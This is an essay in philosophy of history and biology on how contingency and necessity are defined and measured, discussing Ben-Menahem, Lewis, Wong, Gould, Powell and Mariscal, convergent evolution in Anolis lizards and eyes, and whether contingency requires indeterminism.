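Ben-Menahem proposed in *Historical contingency* (1997) that an outcome's contingency increases in proportion to its sensitivity to initial conditions, and that its necessity decreases as that sensitivity increases. Contingency and necessity are then opposite ends of one scale. An outcome is closer to the necessary end if it would still have happened after larger changes in earlier conditions.

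In the bowl with a ridge down the middle, a marble released one centimetre to the left of the ridge ends in cup X, but it would have ended in Y if released a little over a centimetre further right. A marble released nine centimetres to the left also ends in X, and it would take a shift nine times as large to change that. On Ben-Menahem's scale, X is a more necessary result for the second marble than for the first. In the smooth bowl, a marble comes to rest in the same place wherever inside the bowl it is released, so its resting place lies at the necessary end of the scale.

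Gravity and the slope of the bowl explain the first marble's path as completely as the second's, although the first marble's result is much less secure. Ben-Menahem considers this separation of causation from necessity a merit of her proposal. She also thinks the proposal lets historians speak of tendencies without supposing that history has a goal. Marbles tend towards the bottom of the smooth bowl because nearly every starting point leads there.

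Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, a dissertation on how historians explain scientific change, pictures her idea as two bundles of timelines. In one bundle, histories that start close together end far apart, and in the other they converge. Both bundles may be deterministic, as the logistic map is at either growth rate, but a historian who asks what would have happened if things had been slightly different will reach very different answers for the two.

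We can measure a change to a marble's position in centimetres, but we have no such unit for historical changes. Nolan notes in *The Possibilities of History* that historians still rank alternatives as close or remote. In 1941 Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew to Britain to propose an arrangement against the Soviet Union, with almost no prospect of success. Nolan thinks that a pact of this kind in 1936 was also a remote possibility, though perhaps less remote, and that historians could usefully argue about it. He adds that closeness is hard to equate with probability. Two tossed coins are more likely to land as one head and one tail than as two heads, yet nobody would call two heads the more remote possibility. Ben-Menahem's scale and Wong's probabilities can therefore rank the same outcomes differently.

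### The same event under two descriptions

In *Historical Necessity and Contingency*, Ben-Menahem also argues that an event's contingency depends on how we describe it. The First World War, for example, was both "a war between the European powers" and "a war beginning in August 1914", but the outcome may be more stable under one description than the other. An article for the American Historical Association describes the view that Gavrilo Princip, who shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, triggered the war without being its real cause, so another trigger might have led to the same result. If so, the archduke's survival would have prevented a war in August 1914 but not a European war.

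Any history that contains a war beginning in August 1914 also contains a European war, so the broad description survives every change that the narrow one survives, and possibly more. That does not make the broad description stable in an absolute sense. Bouterse points out that it is equally coherent to believe that the war would or would not have happened in nearby histories where the archduke lived. We need evidence to decide, and some of it comes from crises that ended peacefully. Nolan suggests that to explain why global war broke out in 1914 but not in 1911, when France and Germany confronted each other over Morocco, we should study how a war might feasibly have started in 1911. Anyone who thinks that almost any trigger would have started the war has to explain why the Moroccan crisis did not.

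A question about what would have happened can also have a definite answer when the outcome is described broadly but none when it is described narrowly. Nolan thinks it plausible that if John Wilkes Booth had failed to kill Abraham Lincoln in 1865, the United States would still have existed in 1990. He doubts that there is any fact about who would have been its president then, because many alternative histories with different presidents are equally good candidates for what would have followed.

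Gould applied the point to biology in his introduction to Bintliff's *Structure and Contingency* (1999), a collection of essays on evolution and human history. He granted that once mobile animals with many cells exist, elongated ones will predictably evolve matching left and right sides, because that shape works well mechanically. But he thought it contingent that insects prospered and relatives of *Opabinia* did not. He was also confident that nineteenth-century biologists would have accepted evolution if Darwin had never been born, but not that they would have accepted it through a theory as radical as natural selection.

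Gould denied that the details were therefore unimportant. If Paul of Tarsus had never lived, he wrote, Christianity might have died out as a short-lived sect. A detail can determine the broad outline of what comes later, so a historian can't avoid contingency by describing only the large patterns.

### How many outcomes were possible?

Biologists usually cite convergence as evidence against contingency. In *The Domain Relativity of Evolutionary Contingency*, Lewis (2018) argues that the best available definitions of contingency do not support this inference, because they make any degree of contingency compatible with any degree of convergence. The definitions leave out how many outcomes were possible, and when only a few are possible, repetition is almost certain.

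Suppose that eight lineages evolve independently and that each is equally likely to reach any of the possible outcomes. If there are four outcomes, at least two lineages must match. If there are 16, the chance of at least one match is 88 per cent. If there are 1,000, the chance is about 3 per cent, so a match would be surprising only in this last case.

Lewis therefore defines contingency relative to a domain of possibilities and a measure, a rule for how much of the domain any group of possibilities takes up. By that measure, an outcome is contingent to the extent that a small region of starting conditions leads to a large region of outcomes, and convergent to the extent that a large region of starting conditions leads to a small region of outcomes.

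In an invented example, there are 16 possible kinds of ancestral fish, and we follow the descendants of eight, or half of the starting conditions. The descendants can have any of four body shapes and four colours, making 16 possible forms. All eight lineages become streamlined, and two end up with each colour. The last column divides the share of outcomes reached by the share of starting conditions followed, so a figure above 1 means the lineages have spread out and a figure below 1 means they have drawn together.

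| How we group the outcomes | Possible | Reached | Share reached | Ratio to starting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour together | 16 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Shape only | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Colour only | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Evolution looks convergent if we group the fish by shape and contingent if we group them by colour. The result also depends on the size of the domain. If only two shapes had been possible, all eight lineages would still have become streamlined, but half of the starting conditions would have led to half of the outcomes, giving a ratio of 1.

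Changing the measure can also change whether an outcome counts as contingent. Suppose the eight ancestral kinds were rare and together made up only a tenth of all the ancestral fish. If we weight each kind by its number of fish instead of counting each kind once, the starting share falls from a half to a tenth. The ratio for shape then rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so body shape now counts as contingent.

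Lewis's comparison and Ben-Menahem's scale can give conflicting results when an outcome is described more vaguely. "A red fish" is at least as stable an outcome as "a red, streamlined fish", because any change that preserves the second also preserves the first. Yet when we group the fish by colour alone, Lewis's ratio rises from 0.5 to 2. Ben-Menahem's scale measures how stable one outcome is, whereas the ratio measures how widely a set of histories spreads over everything that could have happened. Someone who calls evolution contingent might mean either.

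Counting works for 16 kinds of fish, but real histories could have differed in infinitely many ways. Wong points out that we therefore can't measure an outcome's contingency by counting the histories that contain it. We could rank the histories by how closely they resemble actual history, but he prefers to assign them probabilities, because a ranking doesn't give degrees of contingency.

### Which histories count

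The set of alternative histories also needs limits. Wong (2019), in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies*, calls this set the modal range and argues that a claim about contingency is not fully defined without one. The histories in a range may differ in their starting conditions, their geography, how their organisms develop, or even their laws of nature. Some ranges are too wide to be useful, since all our observations come from a world with one set of laws, and others are too narrow to be interesting.

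A person can consistently judge evolution to be contingent over one range and not over another. According to Wong, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij accepts contingency for early periods such as the Cambrian but firmly denies it for later ones, when inherited features heavily restrict what lineages can become. Wong reads Gould in a similar way. Gould described how crustaceans repeatedly evolved feeding limbs because their ancestors' pattern of development favoured them, but he held that this pattern could easily have been different. Critics have nonetheless portrayed him as denying that evolution ever repeats itself.

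Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pattern of development arises in one tenth of the histories that start in the early Cambrian. Feeding limbs evolve with probability 0.95 in histories with the pattern and 0.02 in histories without it. If the modal range contains only histories that already have the pattern, the probability of feeding limbs is 0.95. If it contains all the histories from the early Cambrian onwards, the probability is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.113. Feeding limbs are robust over the later range and contingent over the earlier one, so the two claims are compatible.

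Wong notes that people who disagree about whether an outcome was inevitable need not be talking past each other even if they have different ranges of histories in mind, as long as one range contains the other. An outcome that occurs in every history of the wider range also occurs in every history of the narrower one, so one exception in the narrower range refutes the claim that the outcome is inevitable in either.

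The modal range also clears up a puzzle in Gould's introduction to the essays. He wrote that someone who knew every detail of a certain pond might predict the adaptation that later allowed the descendants of its fish to invade the land, but that over millions of years the same adaptation is just one more contingency. The prediction concerns only histories that contain that pond and those fish, while the longer view also includes histories in which the pond dried up early or never formed. Gould attributed the change to the loss of evidence about the pond, but this simpler explanation would hold even if the evidence were perfect.

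How contingent an outcome is depends on the date as well as the range. In *The Topography of Historical Contingency* (2012), Robert Inkpen and Derek Turner picture history as a landscape that changes over time, so that what is likely at one moment may be unlikely at another. In *Scientific Knowledge & the Deep Past*, Currie discusses their picture alongside the philosopher William Wimsatt's idea that an accidental feature can become necessary once later features depend on it, as may have happened with the genetic code. Currie notes that events can also become less likely as time passes. According to Bouterse, someone who thinks that the content of science is contingent should expect the science of 2065 to have been much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because many paths that were once open had closed by 2015.

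A thing's stability can therefore be a product of its history. The alliance between flowering plants and their insect pollinators has lasted for about a hundred million years. Currie thinks its stability plausibly depended on the break-up of an ancient supercontinent and on how flexibly flowering plants develop. He calls such things "peculiar" and objects that accounts based on sensitivity or path dependence struggle with them. Dinosaurs dominated life on land for over a hundred million years, and this robustness does not make them any less historical.

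### What in science is contingent, and on what?

Historians and philosophers of science have a similar dispute over whether any successful investigation of the same subject would have reached roughly the same results. Ian Hacking called those who think so "inevitabilists" and their opponents "contingentists", and invited readers to rate themselves from one, for a strong inevitabilist, to five, for a strong contingentist. Martin (2013) rejects the rating in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* He argues that the two sides differ over what is contingent and what it depends on, which no number can express.

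Martin starts from Beatty's two senses and subdivides both. Within the unpredictability sense, he separates the claim that history contains real randomness from the weaker claim that some specified set of causes is insufficient to determine the outcome. He places Gould's argument against relying on natural selection alone under the weaker claim.

Martin divides the causal-dependence sense into five types according to which part of science might have been different. Trivial contingency concerns everyday events. For example, if the Braggs, a family of physicists who helped develop X-ray crystallography, had gone into sheep shearing, the discovery of DNA's structure would have taken another route. Sociocultural contingency concerns institutions and research communities. Methodological contingency concerns tools and techniques, such as geneticists' choice of the fruit fly as a standard experimental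 animal. Interpretive contingency concerns how scientists interpret data that allow more than one reading, as when physicists preferred Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics to David Bohm's. Theoretical contingency concerns the theories themselves.

For each type, we can ask what the part in question depends on. The historian Paul Forman claimed that physicists accepted indeterminacy in quantum theory because of the unstable culture of Weimar Germany. Andrew Pickering thinks physics could have been just as successful without quarks, the particles that make up protons. Hacking reads him as saying that theories depend on instruments and earlier theories. Forman and Pickering both hold that theories are contingent, but a historian could accept either explanation and reject the other.

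Martin points out that someone who thinks methods are contingent and interpretations inevitable is neither more nor less of a contingentist than someone who thinks the reverse. This is a good argument against rating how contingentist a person's view of science is as a whole. But a single result can still be more or less contingent relative to a fixed range of histories. For example, we can ask how large a change in earlier conditions the concept of a quark would have survived. The ways Desjardins says contingency can vary also apply to individual processes.

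Hacking thinks the questions scientists find worth asking are contingent, but that once they have asked a question and answered it satisfactorily, the answer is in some sense inevitable. On this view, how contingent the quark is depends on the range of histories considered. It may be contingent across all possible histories of physics, but nearly inevitable across those in which physicists ask what protons are made of and manage to find out.

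### Why some courses of history are robust

Philosophers of biology have mostly debated whether life's history is contingent. Sterelny's *Contingency and History* (2016) asks why some courses of human history are robust and others fragile, without claiming that history as a whole is either. He compares contrasting cases, and his sources include studies of the outbreak of war in 1914, the Gettysburg campaign in the American Civil War, the territorial expansion of the Nuer of East Africa, and the fall in birth rates in modern societies.

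Sterelny identifies population-wide processes shaped by fairly stable institutions as an important source of robustness. Their outcomes depend on the combined effect of many people's actions, and no one person's choice makes much difference. Falling birth rates look like an example. Suppose that each of 1,001 couples independently has a 60 per cent chance of deciding on a small family. The chance that most of them decide against one is less than one in a billion. If one ruler with the same 60 per cent chance decided for everybody, the chance of the opposite result would be 40 per cent. If the couples all copied one admired couple instead of deciding independently, the outcome would be nearly as unpredictable as the ruler's decision.

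In Sterelny's account, command-and-control institutions such as armies and monarchies are an important source of contingency because they allow one decision by a general, monarch or chief to redirect a whole population. Currie reports that Sterelny also thinks these institutions make the people in charge more likely to act erratically. The couples in the example differ from the ruler only in number, but on this view the ruler is also harder to predict as an individual.

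The two kinds of history can be connected. Currie finds it ironic that human societies quite reliably develop hierarchies as their populations grow, and that these hierarchies then expose them to the whims of a leader. The existence of rulers in large societies may be a robust outcome even though what a particular ruler does is fragile.

Currie extends the idea to the extinction of the dinosaurs. According to one hypothesis, large plant-eating dinosaurs became less diverse towards the end of the Cretaceous, though no less numerous, which left whole ecosystems dependent on a few species. The fate of any single *Triceratops* would then have made no difference. Almost any sufficiently large shock would have caused the collapse, though nobody could have predicted when. If the hypothesis is right, the altered replay in which the asteroid misses the Earth changes the dinosaurs' history less than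 it seems to, because another shock would probably have come.

### Relative but not subjective

A different description, range or measure can reverse a verdict about contingency, but this does not make contingency a matter of opinion. Many facts are relative in this way. A passenger sitting in a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. We choose which speed to report, but our choice does not make either figure true or false. Similarly, once we have decided to group the fish by shape and count each ancestral kind once, anyone who calculates the ratio correctly will get 0.5.

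Wong's definition applies only within a stated modal range. He says that the choice of range depends on what the investigator wants to know. The probability, if there is one, does not depend on the investigator's interests.

Bouterse's account gives the observer a larger role. He calls an alternative historically possible if nothing in our description of the past rules it out. "There was an attempt on the archduke's life" leaves open whether he survived, whereas "he died that day" rules out his leading the Austro-Hungarian armies in the war. Whether a description rules something out is not a matter of opinion. But Bouterse says we need such descriptions because our knowledge is finite. If they contained only what historians know, an archival discovery could change how contingent the war was. It is better to let the question determine what the description includes, so that a discovery may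 correct our answer without changing the fact itself.

In practice, how specifically we can describe an outcome often depends on the surviving evidence, as Bakaiev notes in a thesis on historical determinism. He connects this specificity with whether an event seems overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes to bring it about. In the collection edited by Bintliff, the geographer I. G. Simmons observes that people could domesticate a crop in as little as 20 or 30 years and rarely needed more than 200. Archaeologists who work on a scale of thousands of years will therefore miss many of the attempts that failed and the communities that went back to gathering, so the shift to agriculture looks steady, and more inevitable than it may have been.

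A claim that a result was inevitable can state its conditions clearly even if they are badly chosen. The physicist Sheldon Glashow holds that intelligent aliens would arrive at physical laws equivalent to ours. Martin reports Hacking's objection that an inevitabilist can protect such a claim by requiring the aliens to ask the same questions, use the same instruments and start from the same assumptions. The claim is then only that nearly identical investigations have nearly identical results, which is objective but of no interest to anyone who wonders whether physics could have been different.

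The measure is harder to defend than the description or the range. We could in principle find the right weights for the ancestral fish by surveying the lakes. It is much less clear what would make one set of weights correct for alternative versions of the Cambrian seas, and without correct weights the histories in a range have no objective average.

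## Does convergent evolution show that outcomes would recur?

We can't observe alternative versions of the Cambrian seas, so some biologists treat the many lineages that evolved side by side in our one history as repeated trials. Ichthyosaurs were reptiles and dolphins are mammals, yet both evolved flippers after their ancestors returned to the sea. If lineages with different starting points evolve much the same form, that form seems to depend little on the starting point. Given enough cases like this, we might infer that replaying the whole history of life would produce many of the same forms.

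Like Conway Morris, the palaeontologist George McGhee argues from convergence that evolutionary outcomes would recur. He thinks convergence happens because physics and geometry leave only a few ways to solve a functional problem. Powell and Mariscal point out that the usefulness of a trait such as flippers is not enough to support this argument. Problems such as moving through water must also come up throughout the history of life, good solutions must be few, and selection must be able to reach them from very different ancestors.

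### Lizards on four islands

Philosophers have argued a good deal about a study of *Anolis* lizards, or anoles, by Losos, Jackman and colleagues (1998), whose opening sentences ran Beatty's two senses together. The study compared the anoles of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of these islands, but the same types of species appear on all of them. As Beatty describes it, each island has a twig anole, which has short legs, searches slowly along thin branches and relies on camouflage, and a trunk-ground anole, which has longer legs, lives on tree trunks and the ground, and runs after its prey. Two other types live on other parts of the trees. Biologists call these types ecomorphs, and have tested how well their bodies suit their habitats by chasing lizards along rods of different thicknesses and timing them.

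The team measured 46 anole species and used DNA to reconstruct their family tree, which showed that the types had evolved separately on different islands. If each type had evolved only once and then spread from island to island, a twig anole from Cuba would be more closely related to a twig anole from Jamaica than to Cuba's other anoles. In an interview with Sridhar (2020), *Revisiting Losos et al. 1998*, Losos said newer genetic data had changed only minor details.

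The islands do not match completely. According to the blog Anole Annals (2013), Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles, neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles, and some habitat specialists are unique.

Beatty saw that the study bears on both senses of contingency, because when lineages end up alike, neither their different starting points nor later accidents can have made much difference. Both Beatty and Losos's team read the result as evidence against Gould.

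Losos recalls that Gould accepted the result but denied that it tested his idea, which concerned the origin of body plans and much longer stretches of time. The team itself thought that history had little discernible effect in comparisons between islands but mattered within each island, because once a species has filled a niche, competition keeps others out. They found only two cases in which the same ecomorph had evolved more than once on one island.

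### What the lizards share

The philosopher Russell Powell gave a fuller defence of Gould. In his dissertation, *Reading the Book of Life*, Powell (2008) distinguished two reasons why lineages may independently evolve the same trait. In convergent evolution proper, an outside pressure such as the drag of water pushes lineages with different ways of building a body towards the same shape. In parallel evolution, the lineages have inherited the same developmental machinery (the genes and processes that turn an egg into an adult), which makes some changes easy and others very hard. In one chapter, he argues that Beatty was wrong to think that repeated ecomorphs undermine Gould's thesis. He later published a reply to Beatty, *Contingency and convergence in macroevolution* (Powell 2009).

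Powell argues that only the machinery directly responsible for a trait counts in distinguishing parallel from convergent evolution. This answers the possible objection that the two differ only in degree because all living things share some machinery. His argument uses the idea of screening off. A nearer cause screens off a more distant one if, once we know the nearer cause, knowing the distant one doesn't help us predict the effect. Two washing machines may have the same start button and run different programmes. Once we know the programme, knowing about the button doesn't help us predict how the clothes will come out. Similarly, two animals may share a gene that switches on the building of an organ without sharing the processes that shape it.

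Powell and Mariscal apply this to the anoles. The lizards on every island descended from anoles whose bodies developed in very similar ways, so the "repeated trials" hold constant what Gould thought could easily have been different. Convergence shows that an outcome does not depend on the ways the lineages differ, such as the anoles' islands, mutations and accidents, but it leaves open whether the outcome depends on what they share.

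The anoles' similar starting points are an advantage for testing contingency in the unpredictability sense. The lizards are decent evidence that, given an ancestral anole and a Caribbean island, chance events do little to change the main types that evolve. But they are too alike to show whether outcomes depend on distant ancestry, which is a flaw if we want to test the causal-dependence sense.

Powell and Mariscal focus their complaint on distant ancestry because they read Gould as claiming that many important outcomes are radically contingent, meaning that they depend on events that most alternative histories would lack. They treat this as a claim about possibility, not knowledge. Even if an observer in the late Cretaceous had foreseen the asteroid, the end of the dinosaurs and the spread of mammals, those events would still be radically contingent if few alternative histories contained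 them. They think Gould encouraged confusion between the two by arguing that because no biologist could have picked the Cambrian survivors in advance, other animals could easily have survived instead. They add that in an infinite universe even very improbable histories would happen somewhere, so the question has to be how *often* an outcome occurs, not whether it could ever occur again.

They call it "Gouldian repetition" when selection repeatedly acts on inherited machinery that was itself radically contingent, as Gould thought the crustaceans' feeding limbs were, and they call every other repeat "true convergence". Shared machinery is therefore not enough for Gouldian repetition, because it must also have been unlikely to arise. Yet they count the anoles as Gouldian repetitions without showing that the anole way of building a body was unlikely, which is close to what Gould and his opponents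 disagree about. If nine histories out of ten produced animals with something like that machinery, the ecomorphs could be robust over the whole history of animals. Their argument establishes that the lizards provide no evidence about the deep past, but it doesn't show that they support Gould.

### What a repeat is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why twenty repeats among close relatives may be weaker evidence of robustness than three among distant ones. Suppose a form is either robust or radically contingent. Nine in ten developmental plans allow a robust form to evolve, but only one in ten allows a radically contingent form. If a lineage's plan allows the form, the lineage has a 0.9 chance of evolving it in the right environment. Otherwise, the form never evolves. Before looking at any lineages, we give the form a one in ten chance of being robust.

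Suppose twenty related lineages share one plan and have all evolved the form. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9^20 if the form is robust and 0.1 × 0.9^20 if it is radically contingent. The factor 0.9^20 cancels, so the evidence is 9 times more probable if the form is robust. A single lineage would give the same ratio. The other nineteen add nothing because, once we know that the plan allows the form, they are equally likely to evolve it on either hypothesis. By Bayes's theorem, we multiply the starting odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 9 become even, and the form has a 50 per cent chance of being robust.

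If instead three distant lineages, each with its own plan, have evolved the form, each one multiplies the odds by 9. Together they multiply the odds by 729, which brings them to 81 to 1.

| Evidence | Ratio in favour of robustness | Probability that the form is robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| 20 lineages sharing one plan | 9 | 50% |
| 3 lineages with separate plans | 729 | 99% |
| The same 3, with a 1 in 5 chance that they share a plan after all | 37 | 80% |
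| 3 lineages with separate plans, and 3 others that failed to evolve the form | 6.6 | 42% |

The fourth row shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on knowing that the lineages are independent. If a radically contingent form requires a separate lucky plan in each of three lineages, three successes are very surprising. If there is a one in five chance that the three lineages inherited the same plan, one lucky plan may explain all three successes, and the evidence becomes about twenty times weaker.

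Blount and colleagues point out that biologists usually notice convergence after it has happened and rarely know how many lineages faced the same conditions without converging. Sabre teeth, in the last row, evolved at least three times among the Carnivora, the order that includes cats and dogs, and once each in the extinct creodonts and in South American marsupials. Nobody knows how many other predators could have evolved them and did not.

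The nineteen extra relatives still show that lineages with this plan evolve the form reliably, so the form is robust over a modal range that contains only histories with the plan. But we cannot infer from them how many histories would have had the plan.

### Beetles, blubber and ears

Powell and Mariscal use the term "lumping problem" for counting all repeats alike. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, and insects and spiders that mimic ants more than 70 times. Neither count is much evidence of what a replay of evolution would produce, since these repeats depend on there being beetles or ants. If the arthropod body survived the Cambrian by luck, most alternative histories would have no ant mimics, however often they evolved in ours. Powell and Mariscal propose judging a repeat by its specificity, independence and scope.

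Specificity is the number of features that the repeated forms share. Blubber is more specific than insulation, which could also be fur or feathers. McGhee predicts that any large, fast swimmer in the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, would be streamlined and look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. If he means only that it would be streamlined, Gould could agree, because he accepted that physical laws broadly limit how bodies work. If he means that it would also resemble a shark in other ways, there is little evidence for it. Squid are also spindle-shaped but otherwise look little like sharks. Closer resemblances, such as the one between dolphins and ichthyosaurs, occur only among vertebrates, which share a body plan.

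As with the First World War, a vaguer description is more robust but less likely to interest anyone. "Some way of avoiding predators" would presumably evolve in nearly every replay with predators in it, and Gould would not have objected. Powell and Mariscal also criticise him for granting that laws shape the general forms of organisms and then calling those forms less interesting than the details, without giving a reason. They prefer cases that are both specific and widespread. The insect ear, a vibrating drum connected to nerves, has evolved more than 20 times on different parts of insects' bodies, and vertebrates have a similar organ that develops in a radically different way.

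Lineages evolved a trait independently to the degree that they used different developmental machinery. Threespine sticklebacks, small fish that colonised isolated lakes left by glaciers, repeatedly lost much of their pelvic armour by switching off the same gene, Pitx1. But live birth evolved in many distantly related animals using different machinery. How distantly lineages are related is only a rough guide to their independence, since even very distant groups can reuse a gene from a common ancestor. The more direct method is to disable genes in the laboratory and see which ones produce the trait.

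Scope is how common the conditions are that a form needs to evolve. The vessels that carry water through plants evolved far fewer times than beetle-pollinated flowers, but water behaves the same way everywhere, so Powell and Mariscal expect similar vessels elsewhere. The rarest of the necessary conditions limits a repeated form's scope. This criterion is the hardest to apply, because it requires judging how common beetles or backbones would be in histories that nobody has seen.

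### Eyes and minds

Powell and Mariscal's strongest case is the image-forming eye. It is highly specific, with particular arrangements of cornea, lens and retina. Camera-type eyes have evolved in vertebrates, molluscs, arthropods and some relatives of jellyfish, and certain single-celled organisms have something similar. The eye's scope also seems wide, because light is everywhere and the laws of optics do not vary.

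It is more doubtful that complex eyes evolved independently. The ancestor of nearly all animals with left and right sides probably already had light-sensitive cells, and a gene called Pax-6 triggers eye growth in groups as different as vertebrates and arthropods. Powell and Mariscal reply that Pax-6 does not determine the structures that make the eyes alike, and that the common ancestor probably had no complex eye. They leave open whether light-sensitive cells were a lucky accident. Complex eyes are therefore robust across histories that already contain such cells, and perhaps across a wider range.

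A form can be rare among lineages and still occur in nearly every replay. Of the roughly 70 lineages with simple eyespots, the vast majority never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. Failures weighed heavily in the calculation above because a robust form was supposed to evolve almost wherever a plan allowed it, but Powell and Mariscal need only the weaker claim that the form turns up somewhere in most histories. If each of 70 lineages had an independent 5 per cent chance of evolving a lens, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one would do so.

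Animals that form images also need brains that can make sense of them, and such brains have evolved repeatedly too. Powell's 2020 book, *Contingency and Convergence*, extended his approach to the evolution of minds. The doubt about light-sensitive cells applies here too, and the nerve cells of vertebrates, insects and octopuses raise another, since they probably also go back to a shared ancestor. Powell also uses "mind" in a broad sense, and whether a bee or an octopus has one tells us little about whether anything like human intelligence would evolve again, which was Gould's question. Blount and colleagues list our own branch of the apes among the forms that have evolved only once.

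### Forms that evolved only once

Wong calls a form an evolutionary idiosyncrasy if it evolved only once within the modal range. Someone who thinks that forms are robust has to believe that the same environments keep occurring, and that a given environment reliably produces a given form. If both beliefs were true, forms like the platypus should have evolved more than once. Wong therefore argues that each idiosyncrasy is evidence against robustness, whichever belief is false.

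In *Improbable Destinies*, excerpted in Nautilus as *Why Hasn't Evolution Made Another Platypus?* (2017), Losos suggests that the koala may be unique because eucalyptus trees, whose poisonous leaves it eats, grow naturally only in Australia. That explanation does not work for the platypus, which lives in streams and eats crayfish, because North America is also full of streams with crayfish. He suspects that species can often adapt to the same problem in several ways. For example, cheetahs catch antelope by sprinting, while African wild dogs wear them out.

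These explanations support different senses of contingency, although Wong counts them all on the same side. If the koala is unique because of eucalyptus, it is contingent *upon* eucalyptus, but selection may have been quite reliable once the trees were there. If the order of mutations determines which of two equally good solutions evolves, the outcome is contingent in the unpredictability sense. Ancestry can also make a solution hard to reach. Losos imagines that a swimming bird might do best with a long, muscular tail like a crocodile's. But birds lost their bony tails over a hundred million years ago, and a short one might only get in the way, so selection improves the feet or wings instead. This is causal dependence again, as with the whale's pelvis.

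Biologists have tested the prediction that evolution repeats itself less often when several solutions work equally well. In threespine sticklebacks, the shape of the lower jaw closely determines its leverage, whereas different arrangements of two other feeding structures work about equally well. According to Wong, a 2017 study found less repeated evolution in those two structures than in the lower jaw.

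To weigh one-offs against convergences, Wong imagines that researchers in South America record 64 one-offs and 36 convergences. Let θ be the probability that the next form they examine is a one-off, where 0 means complete robustness and 1 means complete contingency. The probability of the data is the number of ways of ordering 64 one-offs and 36 convergences, multiplied by θ^64 × (1 − θ)^36, and it is largest when θ is 0.64. The data are about 53 times more probable if θ is 0.64 than if it is 0.5. Wong's printed figure for 0.5, about 8 × 10^−31, is the probability of one particular ordering. Counting all the orderings gives about 0.0016, but the ratio is the same because the number of orderings cancels.

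This calculation puts a number on contingency, but the number depends on which cases go into the two lists. If most of the 36 convergences are like the anoles, they are weak evidence about distant histories, yet the calculation gives them the same weight as eyes. Some forms may also only appear to be unique. Vermeij attributes the apparent uniqueness of 23 forms to gaps in the record, though Wong replies that Vermeij requires uniqueness across all of time and space, which almost nothing could satisfy.

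The lizards suggest a more basic objection. On most of the islands, each ecomorph evolved only once, because the first lineage into a niche keeps competitors out. A biologist who knew only Jamaica might conclude that the twig anole was a fluke, although twig anoles also evolved on the other islands. For a form that can spread around the world, the whole Earth may be like one island, so even a robust form may evolve exactly once. Wong mentions this kind of exclusion only in a note, where he treats it as a case of a unique environment. But it weakens his inference, because it makes one-offs much less surprising if forms are robust.

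Wong recognises that some one-off outcomes are better evidence of contingency than others. Lineages with different developmental machinery can be expected to end up different, so a one-off is stronger evidence when it evolves in one of several lineages with the same machinery, as when one of Lenski's twelve populations began to feed on citrate. The number of opportunities also matters, and the case for contingency would be stronger if only one population in 12,000 had evolved the ability. Close relatedness therefore strengthens one-offs as evidence for contingency, although it weakens repeats as evidence against it. Wong is wrong, however, to say that improbable historical events cannot explain divergence from similar starting points. He counts random mutations and their order among those events, and they are the best explanation of the citrate case.

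### Close relatives and distant ones

Blount and colleagues found both lists impressive. Convergence is more common than most biologists would have expected twenty years earlier. For instance, several unrelated groups of plants on waterlogged, nutrient-poor soils evolved pitchers that trap insects. But lineages facing the same problem often solve it differently. Woodpeckers extract grubs from wood with a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur of Madagascar, uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. New Zealand has no native land mammals except bats, and the animals that evolved there include kiwis, flightless parrots and giant snails. This gives little reason to expect that life on an Earth-like planet would resemble life on Earth.

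Blount and colleagues think that lists of convergent cases cannot yield a satisfactory measure of how repeatable evolution is, because nobody knows how many lineages failed to converge. They base their overall conclusion on the trend that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, but different outcomes become more likely the longer lineages have been apart. The trend has exceptions, though the laboratory experiments tentatively support it. In a 2010 review, Losos had similarly found that whole sets of species rarely evolve in parallel as the anoles did, and that those that do are usually close relatives in the same region that do not spread easily.

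This trend fits Gould's view, because repetition that depends on inherited machinery should fade as lineages lose what they had in common. But Blount and colleagues also give an explanation that his opponents could accept. Close relatives tend to live in similar ways, so selection could push them in similar directions without shared machinery being responsible. Genetic evidence can help separate the two explanations. When lineages converge, close relatives are more likely than distant ones to have changed the same gene. Similar ways of life alone would not obviously produce this pattern, because selection acts on what a gene does for the animal, and changes in different genes can often have the same effect. Shared inheritance is therefore probably at least part of the reason.

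## Is contingency compatible with determinism?

Wagenmakers pointed out that if determinism is true, an exact replay of life's history would repeat it. Under determinism, then, nothing could be contingent in the strictest version of the unpredictability sense, which requires the complete state of the world to allow more than one future. The causal-dependence sense is compatible with determinism, since the marble in the bowl with a ridge satisfies it without any chance.

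Wong set aside a further problem for the formal accounts. A determinist who can make sense of alternative histories still has to explain where their probabilities come from.

### Beatty's change of position

In 2006 Beatty treated determinism as irrelevant, since the unpredictability version denied only that selection alone could guarantee an outcome. In *What are narratives good for?* (2016), he asked what point there would be in narrating events in an entirely deterministic world to a reader who already knew its laws and initial conditions. He evidently thought there would be none. A manuscript he wrote with Desjardins and Crawford makes a stronger claim, quoted by Ereshefsky and Turner, that "history only really matters in an indeterministic world". The 2016 question concerns only a reader who knows everything relevant, so it leaves room for history to matter to ordinary people in a deterministic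 world, which the manuscript's claim rules out.

Beatty argued for a link between contingency and indeterminism in his 2017 blog post. To say that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs is partly to say that they would have lasted longer without it. Many philosophers assess such a claim by imagining a world with our laws and our history right up to the impact, but no impact. Under determinism no such world is possible, because that history and those laws together produce the impact. Determinists who use this method therefore allow the imagined world a "minor miracle", a small breach of its laws. Beatty sees the same flaw in the altered replay, where someone has to intervene to change the starting state. An indeterminist needs no miracle because the same past could continue in two ways.

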